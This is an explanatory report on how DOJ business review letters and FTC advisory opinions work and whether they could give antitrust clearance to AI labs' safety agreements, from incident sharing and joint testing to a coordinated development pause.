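# Business review letters and FTC advisory opinions as antitrust clearance for AI safety agreements

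## What are business review letters and FTC advisory opinions, and how does a firm get one?

A business review letter is a written statement from the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice (DOJ) on whether it currently intends to challenge conduct that a firm has proposed but not yet begun. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces federal antitrust law, issues a similar document called an advisory opinion. Firms use both to learn how the enforcers view an arrangement with competitors, such as a joint venture or an exchange of information, before they commit to it. Neither document is an antitrust exemption, which is a statutory rule that takes specified conduct outside antitrust liability.

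People who work on AI risk have taken an interest in these procedures because any safety agreement (an arrangement to reduce the risks of AI models) between the companies that build the most capable models is an agreement between competitors. Shared testing of models may have little effect on competition, but a coordinated pause, in which several labs stop certain development when a model shows dangerous capabilities, raises more antitrust concern. In September 2026 the leaders of several labs publicly backed a slower pace of development, and an antitrust suit followed within a week.

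### Section 1 and the people who can enforce it

The relevant law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains trade in some way, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section to forbid only unreasonable restraints, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, gives the rule in that form. Section 1 covers only agreements, so a lab that decides alone to delay a model does not violate it. Two labs that promise each other the same delay have made the kind of agreement it covers, though the restraint must also be unreasonable to be illegal. The agreement need not be in writing, since courts can infer one from what firms did and told each other.

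Courts judge agreements by one of two tests. Under the first, some agreements are per se illegal, meaning that a court condemns them without examining their actual effects or justifications. The standard examples are price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up customers. An output restriction, in which competitors agree to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would, is usually also per se illegal when it serves no wider joint project, because firms can raise prices by jointly cutting supply just as they can by agreeing on the price.

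Everything else falls under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show harm in a defined market, often by showing that the defendants have market power. The defendants then offer a justification, such as a better product or lower costs, and the plaintiff can respond that they could have achieved the same benefit while restricting competition less. Public safety does not count as a benefit by itself. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this justification.

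Several parties can bring an antitrust case. The Division can sue in civil court and can also prosecute, mainly for per se offences, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. The FTC, which the Department of Justice (2018) describes as the second federal enforcer, has no criminal powers but can challenge the same agreements under its own statute, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. State attorneys general can sue under federal law, and states also have their own antitrust laws, many of which Chambers notes are modelled closely on the federal ones. Private parties who have suffered injury can recover three times their damages. These suits are common enough that the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 2015–2024* give them as the reason prosecutors often do not seek restitution in criminal cases.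 A response from the Division or the FTC states only that agency's position, so the states and private plaintiffs can still disagree and sue.

### The Antitrust Division's procedure

The rules for business review letters are in a single regulation, 28 C.F.R. 50.6, reproduced in the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*. According to the regulation, the DOJ has no authority to give advisory opinions to private parties, but the Antitrust Division can state its enforcement intentions. The practice grew out of a "railroad release", under which the Division would forgo criminal proceedings, and later expanded to cover mergers. The DOJ issued the present regulation in 1968 and amended it in 1973 and 1977.

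One or more firms begin by writing to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Division. The request may concern domestic or foreign commerce, but it must be about future conduct. Requests about ongoing conduct are the kind the Division most often turns away at the start, according to a Department of Justice explanation of the procedure. Labs that already exchange test results could presumably ask only about a new or altered arrangement. The Division may also refuse a request at its discretion, and if another regulator must approve the conduct, it will normally wait for that approval. A letter covers only the parties that joined in the request, so every lab in a safety agreement would have to sign the request to be covered, and a lab that joined the agreement later would not be.

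The requesting parties must make "full and true disclosure" to the Division. With the request, they must send all relevant data, complete copies of the operative documents and a detailed statement of any oral side understandings. They must also supply any further information the Division asks for and promptly confirm in writing anything they provide orally. Staff lawyers investigate independently as they think appropriate.

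The Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review* describes an optional faster track for the two most common types of request, joint ventures and information exchanges. If the parties submit a specified set of materials at the outset, the Division will try its best to answer within 60 to 90 days, though the DOJ calls these figures targets and the programme a pilot. Partners in a joint venture must identify everyone who competes in the relevant markets, with market shares or capacities, and name the firms that could enter within a year or two. They must also list the venture's ten largest customers, describe any limits on the partners' freedom to compete with the venture, and provide each partner's business plans from the previous two years for any product the venture will offer. For an information exchange, the Division asks for a sample of the information, how specific and recent it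 is, and what safeguards keep one firm's data from its rivals. Both lists include any document that discusses whether the plan is legal under antitrust law, which companies do not usually volunteer.

Requesters generally receive one of three answers:

- The Division does not presently intend to bring an enforcement action.
- The Division declines to state its intentions, in which case it may or may not sue.
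- The Division will sue if the parties go ahead.

Only a written letter signed by the Assistant Attorney General or a delegate counts as clearance. The regulation rules out oral clearance, so encouragement from staff on the telephone has no standing. A favourable letter states the Division's intention on the date of signature, and the Division "remains completely free" to sue later if it comes to believe that the public interest requires it. According to the regulation, the Division has never brought a criminal case over conduct that it had said it did not intend to challenge, where the parties had disclosed everything when they asked. This describes past practice and does not cover civil suits.

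When the Division answers a request, it places the request and its letter in a public file and usually issues a press release. It adds the supporting information within 30 days and keeps it there for a year. A party that wants to withhold something must identify the exact passages, state the shortest period of secrecy it needs and show good cause, such as damage to its dealings with customers or competitors. The Division decides whether to agree, and the Department of Justice says that in practice it withholds the sort of confidential commercial information that freedom-of-information law already protects. The regulation also makes publication subject to limits arising from statute, executive order or "the national interest", which could matter for a request that described what an attacker could do with a model.

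A party may withdraw its request at any time, but the Division can still keep the documents, use them "for all governmental purposes" and act on what it has learned.

### The FTC's procedure

Under the FTC's rules (16 C.F.R. 1.1 to 1.4), any person, partnership or corporation may ask for advice about a course of action it proposes to take. The five-member Commission itself answers, where practicable, when the matter raises a substantial or novel question of fact or law with no clear precedent, or when the subject and the published advice would be of significant public interest. The Commission has authorised its staff to respond in all other cases. Most of the competition opinions the FTC has published in recent decades are staff letters, many of them to groups of doctors and hospitals. There would be a fair case on both grounds for the Commission itself to answer a request about a plan by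 rival labs to limit dangerous development, but the agency decides who responds.

A firm applies for an FTC advisory opinion by writing to the Secretary of the Commission. The request should state the question, cite the provision of law under which it arises and give all the facts the firm believes are material. It should also name the companies involved, since the FTC may not answer a request about unnamed companies. The FTC does not answer hypothetical questions. It will ordinarily refuse a request if the same or substantially the same conduct is under investigation, or is the subject of a proceeding involving the FTC or another government agency. It will also ordinarily refuse if it would need extensive investigation, testing or collateral inquiry to form an informed opinion. That last ground might be a problem for AI labs, because the case for a safety agreement tends to rest on contested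 technical claims about what models can do.

The FTC differs from the DOJ mainly in what happens when the agency changes its mind. The Commission can rescind its advice where the public interest requires, but it must notify the requesting party so that the party can stop the conduct. It also promises not to proceed against anything the party did in good-faith reliance on the advice, if the party presented all the relevant facts fully and accurately and stopped promptly on notice. The DOJ's Antitrust Division makes no comparable promise about civil suits. The Commission's promise does not cover advice from FTC staff, which the Commission may rescind and, when appropriate, follow with an enforcement proceeding. The FTC puts the request and its advice on the public record as soon as the requester has received the answer, subject to legal limits on disclosure. An applicant must ask separately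 for confidential treatment.

| | Business review letter | FTC advisory opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Assistant Attorney General or a delegate | The Commission, on novel or important questions; otherwise its staff |
| Content | The Division's present enforcement intention | The agency's views on the proposed conduct |
| Usual grounds for refusal | Ongoing conduct; pending approval by another regulator; the Division's discretion | Hypothetical questions; conduct under investigation or in a proceeding; need for extensive inquiry |
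| If the agency changes its mind | The Division may sue; it reports no criminal case after full disclosure | The Commission may rescind but will not pursue good-faith reliance on its own advice; staff advice carries no such promise |
| Publication | Request and letter at once; supporting material within 30 days | Request and advice once the requester has the answer |

Firms are not entirely free to choose between the Justice Department and the FTC. Under a long-standing arrangement, the agency that receives a request seeks clearance from the other before taking it up, so that only one of them handles it.

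### How often the Division has answered

The Division issued more than 150 business review letters between 1991 and 2021, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026). Most of them are old, since the Division often issued 20 or more a year in the 1990s but had not issued ten or more in a year since 2000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flurry of DOJ Business Review Letters Breaks Trend* (2020).

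The Department of Justice's tables also include requests that never led to a published letter. *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 1999* covers fiscal years 1999 to 2008, and *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 2010* covers 2010 to 2019. Over those twenty years, the Division closed 120 requests. It granted 69 (a little under three in five), declined to take a position on ten, and denied one. The parties withdrew the other 40.

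The single denial does not show that the Division is lenient, because a requester who learns that the answer will be bad can withdraw before the Division publishes it, as Bloomberg Law points out. The 40 withdrawals are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since the tables give no reasons. Thirteen of them came in fiscal 2003, when pending requests fell from 28 to 6, which looks more like the clearing of a backlog than a run of unfavourable reviews. Either way, few refusals are published, so an outsider can learn a good deal from the published letters about what the Division accepts but very little about what it would refuse.

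Morrison Foerster puts the usual wait at three to six months. Bloomberg Law found that ordinary requests from 2015 to May 2020 took between 79 and 346 days. The Division can move much faster, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Under an emergency programme run with the FTC, it promised answers within a week and produced its first three letters in five to seven days. In one, it told pork producers, who faced closed packing plants and a glut of hogs, that it would not challenge their joint efforts to manage the supply. The precedent is interesting for AI because the conduct came close to coordination on output, but the emergency was visible to everyone and the producers planned to work with the Department of Agriculture.

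Morrison Foerster counts nine letters in 2020. The Department of Justice, whose fiscal years begin in October, records four favourable answers in fiscal 2020 and five in fiscal 2021. Murray (2021), *University Technology Licensing Program Business Review Request*, dated 13 January 2021, was among the last and answered a group of universities that planned to license patents together. From fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2024, the Department's Antitrust Division received two requests, granted none and recorded two withdrawals. Morrison Foerster describes the programme as inactive from the beginning of the Biden administration.

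On 8 July 2026 Dina Kallay, a Deputy Assistant Attorney General in the Division, announced its return at an event held by the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, she gave companies an "open invitation" to submit requests. Kallay seems to have added the announcement on the day, because the prepared text that the DOJ published, *The Innovation Dance*, deals with patents and antitrust and does not mention business review letters. The details therefore rest on the law firm's report. The firm cautioned that the Division is short of staff, its leadership is in flux, and answers may take longer than they used to.

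The Division does not appear to have published any new letter between the announcement and early December 2026, but it did withdraw an old one. *Justice Department Withdraws Business Review Letter Issued to Proxy Advisory Firm* (Department of Justice, 5 August 2026) reports the withdrawal of a 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote their shares. The letter had rested on the understanding that ISS would stay out of its clients' corporate operations, but ISS now sells consulting services to companies. Gerking, Folio and colleagues (2026) stress in *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* that the withdrawal was neither an enforcement action nor a finding of illegality. They advise any holder of an old letter to check that its conduct still matches what it told the Division.

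### The guidelines that used to fill the gap

For most of this period few firms needed a letter, because the two agencies had published general advice. Their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in April 2000, explained how they would analyse joint ventures and similar projects, and described two "safety zones" in which they would not ordinarily bring a challenge. The first covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. The second covered joint research and development where at least three other independent research efforts had the specialised assets and the incentive to pursue a close substitute. Neither zone protected agreements that were per se illegal. A pact among all the leading AI labs would probably have fallen outside both, because it would have exceeded the 20 per cent ceiling and left too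 few independent rivals. A testing project between two smaller developers might well have qualified.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They argued that the guidelines no longer reflected the case law, included safety zones with no basis in the statutes, and did not address newer technologies such as AI. The FTC voted three to two for withdrawal, and the dissenters objected that the majority had not replaced the guidelines. The withdrawal left businesses to rely on the statutes and court decisions.

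Fourteen months later the agencies began to consider a successor. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* (2026), a release of 23 February, opened a joint public inquiry into possible new guidance on collaborations among competitors. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the agencies are still pursuing exchanges of competitively sensitive information, and that in the DOJ's view such an exchange can violate Section 1 even without any agreement on prices or output. Labs that pool test results would need to take that position seriously. New guidelines had still not appeared in July 2026, when Morrison Foerster suggested that their absence might make the revived letters more valuable.

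## Who has proposed this route for AI labs, and how have officials and critics responded?

Few people who have written about antitrust and AI safety put business review letters first. Most would rather redesign the agreements, obtain general guidelines from the agencies or have Congress change the law. Letters became a more serious option in the autumn of 2026, after officials and critics opposed lab leaders' request for an antitrust waiver.

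### An early analysis under European law

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies and suggested how to change each one to comply with competition law. Hua was an antitrust lawyer and Belfield a policy researcher, both affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They analysed EU law, not the US Justice Department's business review procedure. Their work matters to American labs because EU law covers agreements made abroad if they affect trade in the EU.

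The central rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Some agreements, including price fixing and limits on output, count as restrictions "by object", so the authorities need not show any actual effect. The third paragraph exempts an agreement if the companies prove that it produces efficiency gains, gives consumers a fair share of them, imposes no restriction that the gains do not require, and leaves some effective competition. Hua and Belfield compare this exemption to the rule of reason in American law.

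| Form of cooperation | Main concern | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Assist Clause: a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that nears human-level AI, and to help it instead | Labs agree not to compete | Each lab decides alone and does not lobby rivals to join; it moves staff to safety research rather than closing projects |
| Windfall Clause: a promise to give away part of any extremely large profits | Labs hold back sales to stay under the threshold | No mutual promise to sign; a levy only on the amount above the threshold |
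| Mutual monitoring, shared red-teaming (staged attacks to find flaws), incident sharing, reporting of computing power used | Rivals learn each other's research plans, technology or costs | An independent third party does the work; labs share only what is necessary, in aggregated form where possible |
| Advance notice to rivals before a publication or release | As above, and rivals could agree on a delay | A standards body reviews the material against published criteria |
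| Lending staff to a rival | The visitor learns the rival's commercial plans | Contractual limits, training, and a place in a safety team away from sales and strategy |
| Third-party audits; bounties for finding bias or safety flaws | The auditor or bounty hunter passes on sensitive information | An independent auditor open to all labs; minimal disclosure |
| Secure hardware enclaves, standard benchmarks, standard audit trails | The standard shuts out competitors | Voluntary standards, an open process, and access on fair terms |
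| Norms on what research and models to release | Strict norms limit output | Voluntary guidance; redaction or limited circulation rather than a ban |

Many of these changes reduce what one lab learns about another. If two labs audit each other's safety work, for example, each may see the other's algorithms and research plans. An independent auditor can check the same things and report only whether a lab complies. Labs could adopt this design without asking permission, and if they did request a letter from the Justice Department, they would have a simpler arrangement to describe.

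The approach works less well when the agreement is meant to slow development. Hua and Belfield discuss this problem with the Assist Clause, which OpenAI put in its charter in 2018. Having nearly every developer join the leader would slow the race but end competition, while keeping enough capable developers outside to satisfy the law would let the race continue. Hua and Belfield recommend cooperation wide enough to dampen the race while leaving some viable competitors, and they admit that this works against the clause's main objective. Labs would also have to show that racing makes AI less safe, which Hua and Belfield expect to be difficult because competition authorities normally assume that rivalry makes products better and safer. They think ordinary cost savings would be easier to prove.

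Hua and Belfield's account of enforcement explains why a company might want to know in advance whether an agreement is legal. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to stop the conduct. Injured parties can sue for damages in national courts, and a rival that has fallen behind may complain to the Commission. Hua and Belfield note that uncertainty alone could keep companies from cooperating. Even so, they do not propose asking a regulator for an opinion, so people who want labs to use American letters can draw on their designs but cannot cite them as supporters. For the hardest cases, such as an Assist Clause carried out late in the development of advanced AI, they recommend specialist legal advice.

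### Felstead's proposal for the United States

Felstead (2025), a lawyer and AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, discusses the American procedure directly in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Felstead argues that most safety agreements would probably survive a challenge, including agreements to test each other's models, share incident reports and jointly build models for safety research. But labs may avoid this work anyway, because an investigation is expensive and harms the target's reputation even when the target wins.

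Felstead prefers legislation, and one option is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The act guarantees the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures, and those that notify the government can limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. Felstead supports the act's approach by citing a 2024 Brookings Institution article in which Tom Wheeler and Blair Levin argued that AI needs both competition and safety. Felstead reads the act as excluding output restrictions and therefore not protecting a coordinated pause. Congress could add an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, as long as the labs agreed on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

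The other legislative model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging information or assistance about the risks of advanced AI models. Its draft would still let the DOJ and the FTC seek a court order against anticompetitive conduct. Felstead thinks the draft has considerable merit.

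Because Congress may not act, Felstead also proposes that the agencies replace the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in 2024. New guidelines could include a safe harbour for joint safety research, or simply state that the agencies would assess it under the rule of reason. The agencies could instead issue a shorter joint policy statement, as they did on cybersecurity in 2014.

Business review letters come last in this list. Felstead sees no legal barrier to a lab requesting one, but no lab had done so by November 2025. One possible reason, Felstead suggests, is that the DOJ might decline to state its intentions, which would leave labs more uncertain than before and afraid of investigation. Felstead proposes that the DOJ encourage requests so that labs would feel more comfortable approaching it.

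The fear is reasonable, since the Division sometimes declines to take a position, but it is probably only part of the explanation. A simpler reason is that almost nobody was using the programme, so a lab's lawyers would have had little reason to recommend it. The Division's July 2026 invitation to submit requests partly meets Felstead's proposal, but it was not directed specifically at AI labs.

Felstead (2026) returned to the subject in March in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, calling a letter an "alternative, and more onerous" solution compared with new guidelines. The DOJ's disclosure requirements do make a letter more onerous, whereas a lab could use guidelines without submitting anything, and they would cover everyone. Felstead also saw some chance of new guidelines because Andrew Ferguson, by then chair of the FTC, had voted against withdrawing the old ones.

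Guidelines, however, describe how the agencies would treat common arrangements, so a lab with an unusual plan would still have to guess how they would view it. An agreement that depends on the results of tests for dangerous capabilities is unusual enough that the labs involved might want a specific answer even after the agencies issued new guidelines.

### From a request for guidance to a request for a waiver

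Anthropic, the lab that has said most in public about this problem, began by asking regulators to explain what safety coordination current antitrust law permits. It made the request in a 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department. Felstead quotes the submission, which said that clearer rules would "mitigate legal uncertainty and advance shared goals". This was a modest request for an interpretation of existing law, which guidelines could provide for the whole industry or a business review letter for a single plan.

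By June 2026 Anthropic was discussing a much bigger step, a slowdown or pause in frontier development. In an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors, the Anthropic Institute wrote that it would be good for the world to have this option. Anthropic expected to take it if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, replied that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such an agreement, and described a coordinated pause as the kind of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns. The article recommends guidelines on when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. It also suggests a statute requiring labs to stop at specified danger levels, since firms that obey a legal command are not conspiring. It does not mention letters. Felstead reports that several submissions to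 the agencies' 2026 inquiry on collaborations also included requests to protect joint safety work by AI labs.

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as an argument for slower development with a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that American labs could coordinate, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, who test models for dangerous behaviour. Elon Musk of SpaceX also responded favourably.

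An antitrust exemption needs a statute, while a favourable letter would not change the law. A "waiver" is not the same as a letter, but the term has no settled meaning. The closest the executive branch could come to granting one is probably under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which Felstead mentions as a subject for future research. That section allows the President to approve voluntary agreements with industry for national defence, and gives participating companies a possible defence against antitrust claims.

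*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. OpenAI needs neither a waiver nor a business review letter if it slows down entirely on its own, but rivals who answer each other in public can appear to be agreeing. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on that theory, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements.

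Hua and Belfield had warned of much the same problem under EU law. They wrote that if OpenAI's competitors announced their own Assist Clauses, the authorities could treat the series of announcements as a way of reaching a common understanding. They cited an investigation of container shipping companies, in which the European Commission took the preliminary view that public announcements of future price increases broke Article 101 even without direct contact between the firms. A business review is safer because the labs commit themselves only after the DOJ has answered.

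Amodei's request would also not have resolved the antitrust question in Europe, where, as Constantin notes, labs have nobody to ask for a waiver. An agreement cleared by the US government would still have to pass the four tests of Article 101.

### Officials and critics

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", from the business slang "moat" for whatever keeps competitors away from an established firm. It was accusing the leading labs of wanting legal protection to preserve their lead.

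Critics outside the government raised similar doubts about motive. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure can worsen AI's risks, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei proposed to slow, was preparing to go public, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the request for an exemption a "ruse". They did not oppose safety talks themselves, and proposed a way to structure them until Washington provides what they consider real leadership.

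These objections are to an exemption. A business review letter would avoid some of them, including much of the concern about placing labs above the law. It would cover a single plan that the public could read, and the DOJ could change its position if the plan turned out to protect incumbents.

The administration's moat-digging charge applies to a coordinated slowdown itself, as well as to the legal protection for it. If the leading labs stop together, they may keep their positions whether Congress exempts them or the DOJ merely promises not to sue. The Antitrust Division is part of that administration, so it would probably be sceptical of a request to clear a coordinated pause. Shared safety testing is less exposed to this criticism if smaller developers can take part on fair terms, which is one of the conditions Hua and Belfield set for audits and standards.

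Some lawyers think the labs asked for more than they needed. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that existing options give the labs more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests, and that these options offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Like Felstead, Miller thinks much safety cooperation is possible without an exemption.

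### What antitrust experts told the Chamber of Commerce

The clearest support for letters comes from *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber asked antitrust experts about an agreement between AI firms to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and offered them two positions. One was that existing antitrust principles can already separate genuine safety cooperation from harmful restraints. The other was that the labs need an exemption or guidance because such agreements carry obvious legal risk.

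The most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance from the agencies. Two of the quoted experts, whom the Chamber does not name, mentioned letters. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but wanted prompt replies to requests for DOJ business review letters or FTC advisory opinions, to reassure firms and set limits. The same expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The other thought a business review letter "would seem well suited to the issue" and opposed a statutory exemption, but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. Two experts are weak evidence that others prefer letters, though opposition to an exemption was much broader.

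One expert preferred agency guidance to legislation because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance when technology changes, while Congress might write rules that soon became obsolete or served short-term politics. This is a good argument from the public's point of view, but the same flexibility would worry a lab. A company that delays an expensive model, relying on a business review letter, wants the DOJ's position to last at least as long as the delay.

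The same expert objected to weighing lost competition against safety at all, partly because the Supreme Court may have ruled this out in *Professional Engineers*. The expert also argued that agencies lack the expertise to judge safety benefits and might later have to consider many other social goals. A letter would not remove that problem, since the Division's staff would need some basis for finding the agreement acceptable. Another expert wanted the government to regulate AI developers directly, arguing that their conduct had shown they lacked the incentive to keep the public safe. That proposal resembles Felstead's statutory pause and would give labs much less need to agree among themselves.

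### Whether a lab has applied

Felstead said in November 2025, before the Division revived the procedure, that labs had not used it. The public file cannot show whether any lab has applied since, because a pending or withdrawn request might not appear there. The approaches to federal regulators that Law360 describes were about an exemption, not a business review.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would be a natural organiser for a joint request. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share safety information. Members could ask the Division about extending that exchange, though probably not about the exchange as it stands. Anthropic and OpenAI could also build on their 2025 exercise, in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Felstead suggests that fear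 of regulatory scrutiny may have kept them from testing unreleased models. A plan to test those would be new conduct between two identifiable parties, and neither would be promising to delay a product.

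## Which AI safety agreements could the agencies clear?

The Antitrust Division has never published a letter on an agreement between AI labs, but it has cleared similar arrangements in other industries. Its letters on cybersecurity and the Covid-19 pandemic suggest that sharing incident reports carries the least antitrust risk, followed by joint testing, common standards and exchanges of safety research. A coordinated pause carries by far the most risk. The ranking depends mainly on how much the labs learn about each other's commercial plans and on whether each lab remains free to decide what to build and when to release it.

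### Incident reports

In an incident report, a lab tells other labs how a model failed or how someone misused it. The closest precedent is a letter from the Department of Justice (2000) to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for the electricity industry. The institute wanted energy companies to share how they guarded against cyberattacks and what security flaws they had found in particular products. It thought the companies might later exchange reports of attacks in real time.

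Any energy company could join on equal terms, and participants would discuss only physical and computer security. They would not exchange prices, capacity or future plans. Nobody would recommend for or against a vendor's product, so each company would still make its own purchasing decisions. The Division replied that it was "not presently inclined" to sue. It thought these limits should prevent any threat to competition, and that the programme might even help competition if it cut security costs and consumers got the savings.

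In 2014 the security company CyberPoint asked about TruSTAR, a platform on which members would report attacks and work out responses. Members could report anonymously but first had to agree not to share competitively sensitive information, according to the Department of Justice (2014). The Division again had no objection. It considered the purpose of the exchange, the type of information and the safeguards, and concluded that highly technical data about attacks was unlikely to help companies coordinate prices, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Will Not Challenge Cyber Security Data Sharing Platform* (2014). Earlier that year the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission had issued a joint policy statement that also distinguished technical threat data from information about prices, output or business plans. Bill Baer, then head of the Division, confirmed in remarks published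 by the Department of Justice that the analysis in the 2000 letter was still current policy.

A lab's report on how users got around a model's safeguards would fit this pattern fairly well. But the energy companies planned to report flaws in equipment they owned or operated, whereas a lab would often report a flaw in a product it sells, and rivals could mention that flaw to its customers. With only a handful of leading labs, readers could also often guess who wrote an anonymous report. An independent body could reduce both problems by editing reports before passing them on.

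### Joint testing

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, partly to show how labs can work together on safety, Felstead reports. Both companies published their findings. The antitrust risk was low. Customers could already use the models, so the tests revealed neither company's future products. Felstead also mentions no promise by either company to change or withhold a model because of the results.

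Tests on unreleased models could find a danger before the public has access, but they could also show a rival how capable its competitor's next product will be and roughly when it will arrive. To limit such disclosure, Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, recommends tools such as independent administrators, access controls and clean rooms, which are secure settings where approved people can examine sensitive data. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, wants the agencies to treat safety testing as ordinarily good for competition, provided that safety is not a pretext for forming a cartel or excluding rivals.

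With such safeguards, the results labs exchange would resemble the technical data in the cybersecurity letters. Each lab would still have to decide alone what to do about a bad result, because if the labs discussed whether one of them should delay a launch, they would be discussing output.

### Common standards

Labs might also agree on how to run tests or classify incidents. Common methods let customers compare models and save small developers the cost of inventing methods themselves. In 1993 the Division approved of a working group developing tests for smokeless tobacco at the request of the Department of Health and Human Services. The Department of Justice (2020) cited that precedent in a letter to medical suppliers. During the pandemic the Department of Justice also cleared a plan by four companies to help a federal agency design quality standards for blood plasma from recovered Covid-19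 patients.

A federal agency wanted the standard in both cases, so labs would probably improve their chances by working with an agency. They would also need a good technical reason for any requirement that only the largest developers could meet. A standard for measuring a dangerous capability carries much less antitrust risk than a rule about what to do when a model has it. If the labs agree not to release any model above a certain score, they are restricting output, even if they call the agreement a standard.

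### Exchanges of safety research

Safety research can be commercially valuable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a full description of the method may reveal how the lab that developed it trains its models.

In a letter to Eli Lilly and five other drug companies, the Division allowed the competitors to exchange fairly sensitive information. According to the Department of Justice (2020), the companies were developing antibody treatments for Covid-19 and expected demand to exceed what any one of them could make. They wanted to share details of their factories, manufacturing processes, raw materials and available capacity. Sharing capacity information is risky because competitors can use it to coordinate a cut in supply.

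The companies offered four main safeguards:

- Each would share only the capacity that it had independently decided to make available for Covid-19 treatments.
- The exchange would last only as long as the pandemic required.
- Each would make its own decisions about customers, selling terms and investment in new capacity.
- They would not share input costs, production costs or treatment prices.

Eight days after the date of the request, the Division said it did not intend to sue, mainly because the exchange was likely to increase output. It said this position would hold for one year. It noted that the companies would not collaborate on research and development, so each still had a reason to develop a better treatment. The Division accepted that some of the work had already started, although it normally refuses to review ongoing conduct.

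Labs should be careful with this precedent. The Division limited the letter to the pandemic and acknowledged that its expedited review was less thorough than usual. Labs that pool safety research would also be doing joint research, which the drug companies avoided. Joint research is often legal, and Abbott would presume that genuine research ventures help competition. But labs that share all their safety work may stop competing on safety.

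In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over a similar problem. According to the court opinion published by vLex, the department alleged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports that the federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on this equipment, but the suit accused them of "hindering and delaying" it from as early as 1953.

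The parties settled after eight months of negotiation. A later court order published by the Department of Justice dates the final judgment to 29 October 1969. The companies admitted no guilt and paid no fines. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the settlement prohibited them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to take a joint position before regulators on safety and emission standards.

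The case is a poor precedent against a coordinated pause because the carmakers allegedly delayed a safety device, while a pause would delay the dangerous product itself. It also ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. It is more useful as a warning about pooled research. If labs agreed to introduce new safeguards only together, none could win customers by being safer, and the least interested lab might delay the rest. Labs would have a better chance of a favourable letter if they kept their own safety teams and remained free to use any new safeguard immediately.

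### Can safety justify less competition?

A pause would reduce competition on purpose, so labs would need a justification that courts accept. The main obstacle is *Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case about an engineering society whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding by prohibiting members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition leads to inferior and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act reflects Congress's judgment that competition produces better goods and services as well as lower prices. A defendant may argue that its agreement helps competition, but not that competition is bad for its industry. Labs that defend a pause by saying that racing makes AI dangerous would be making nearly the same argument as the society.

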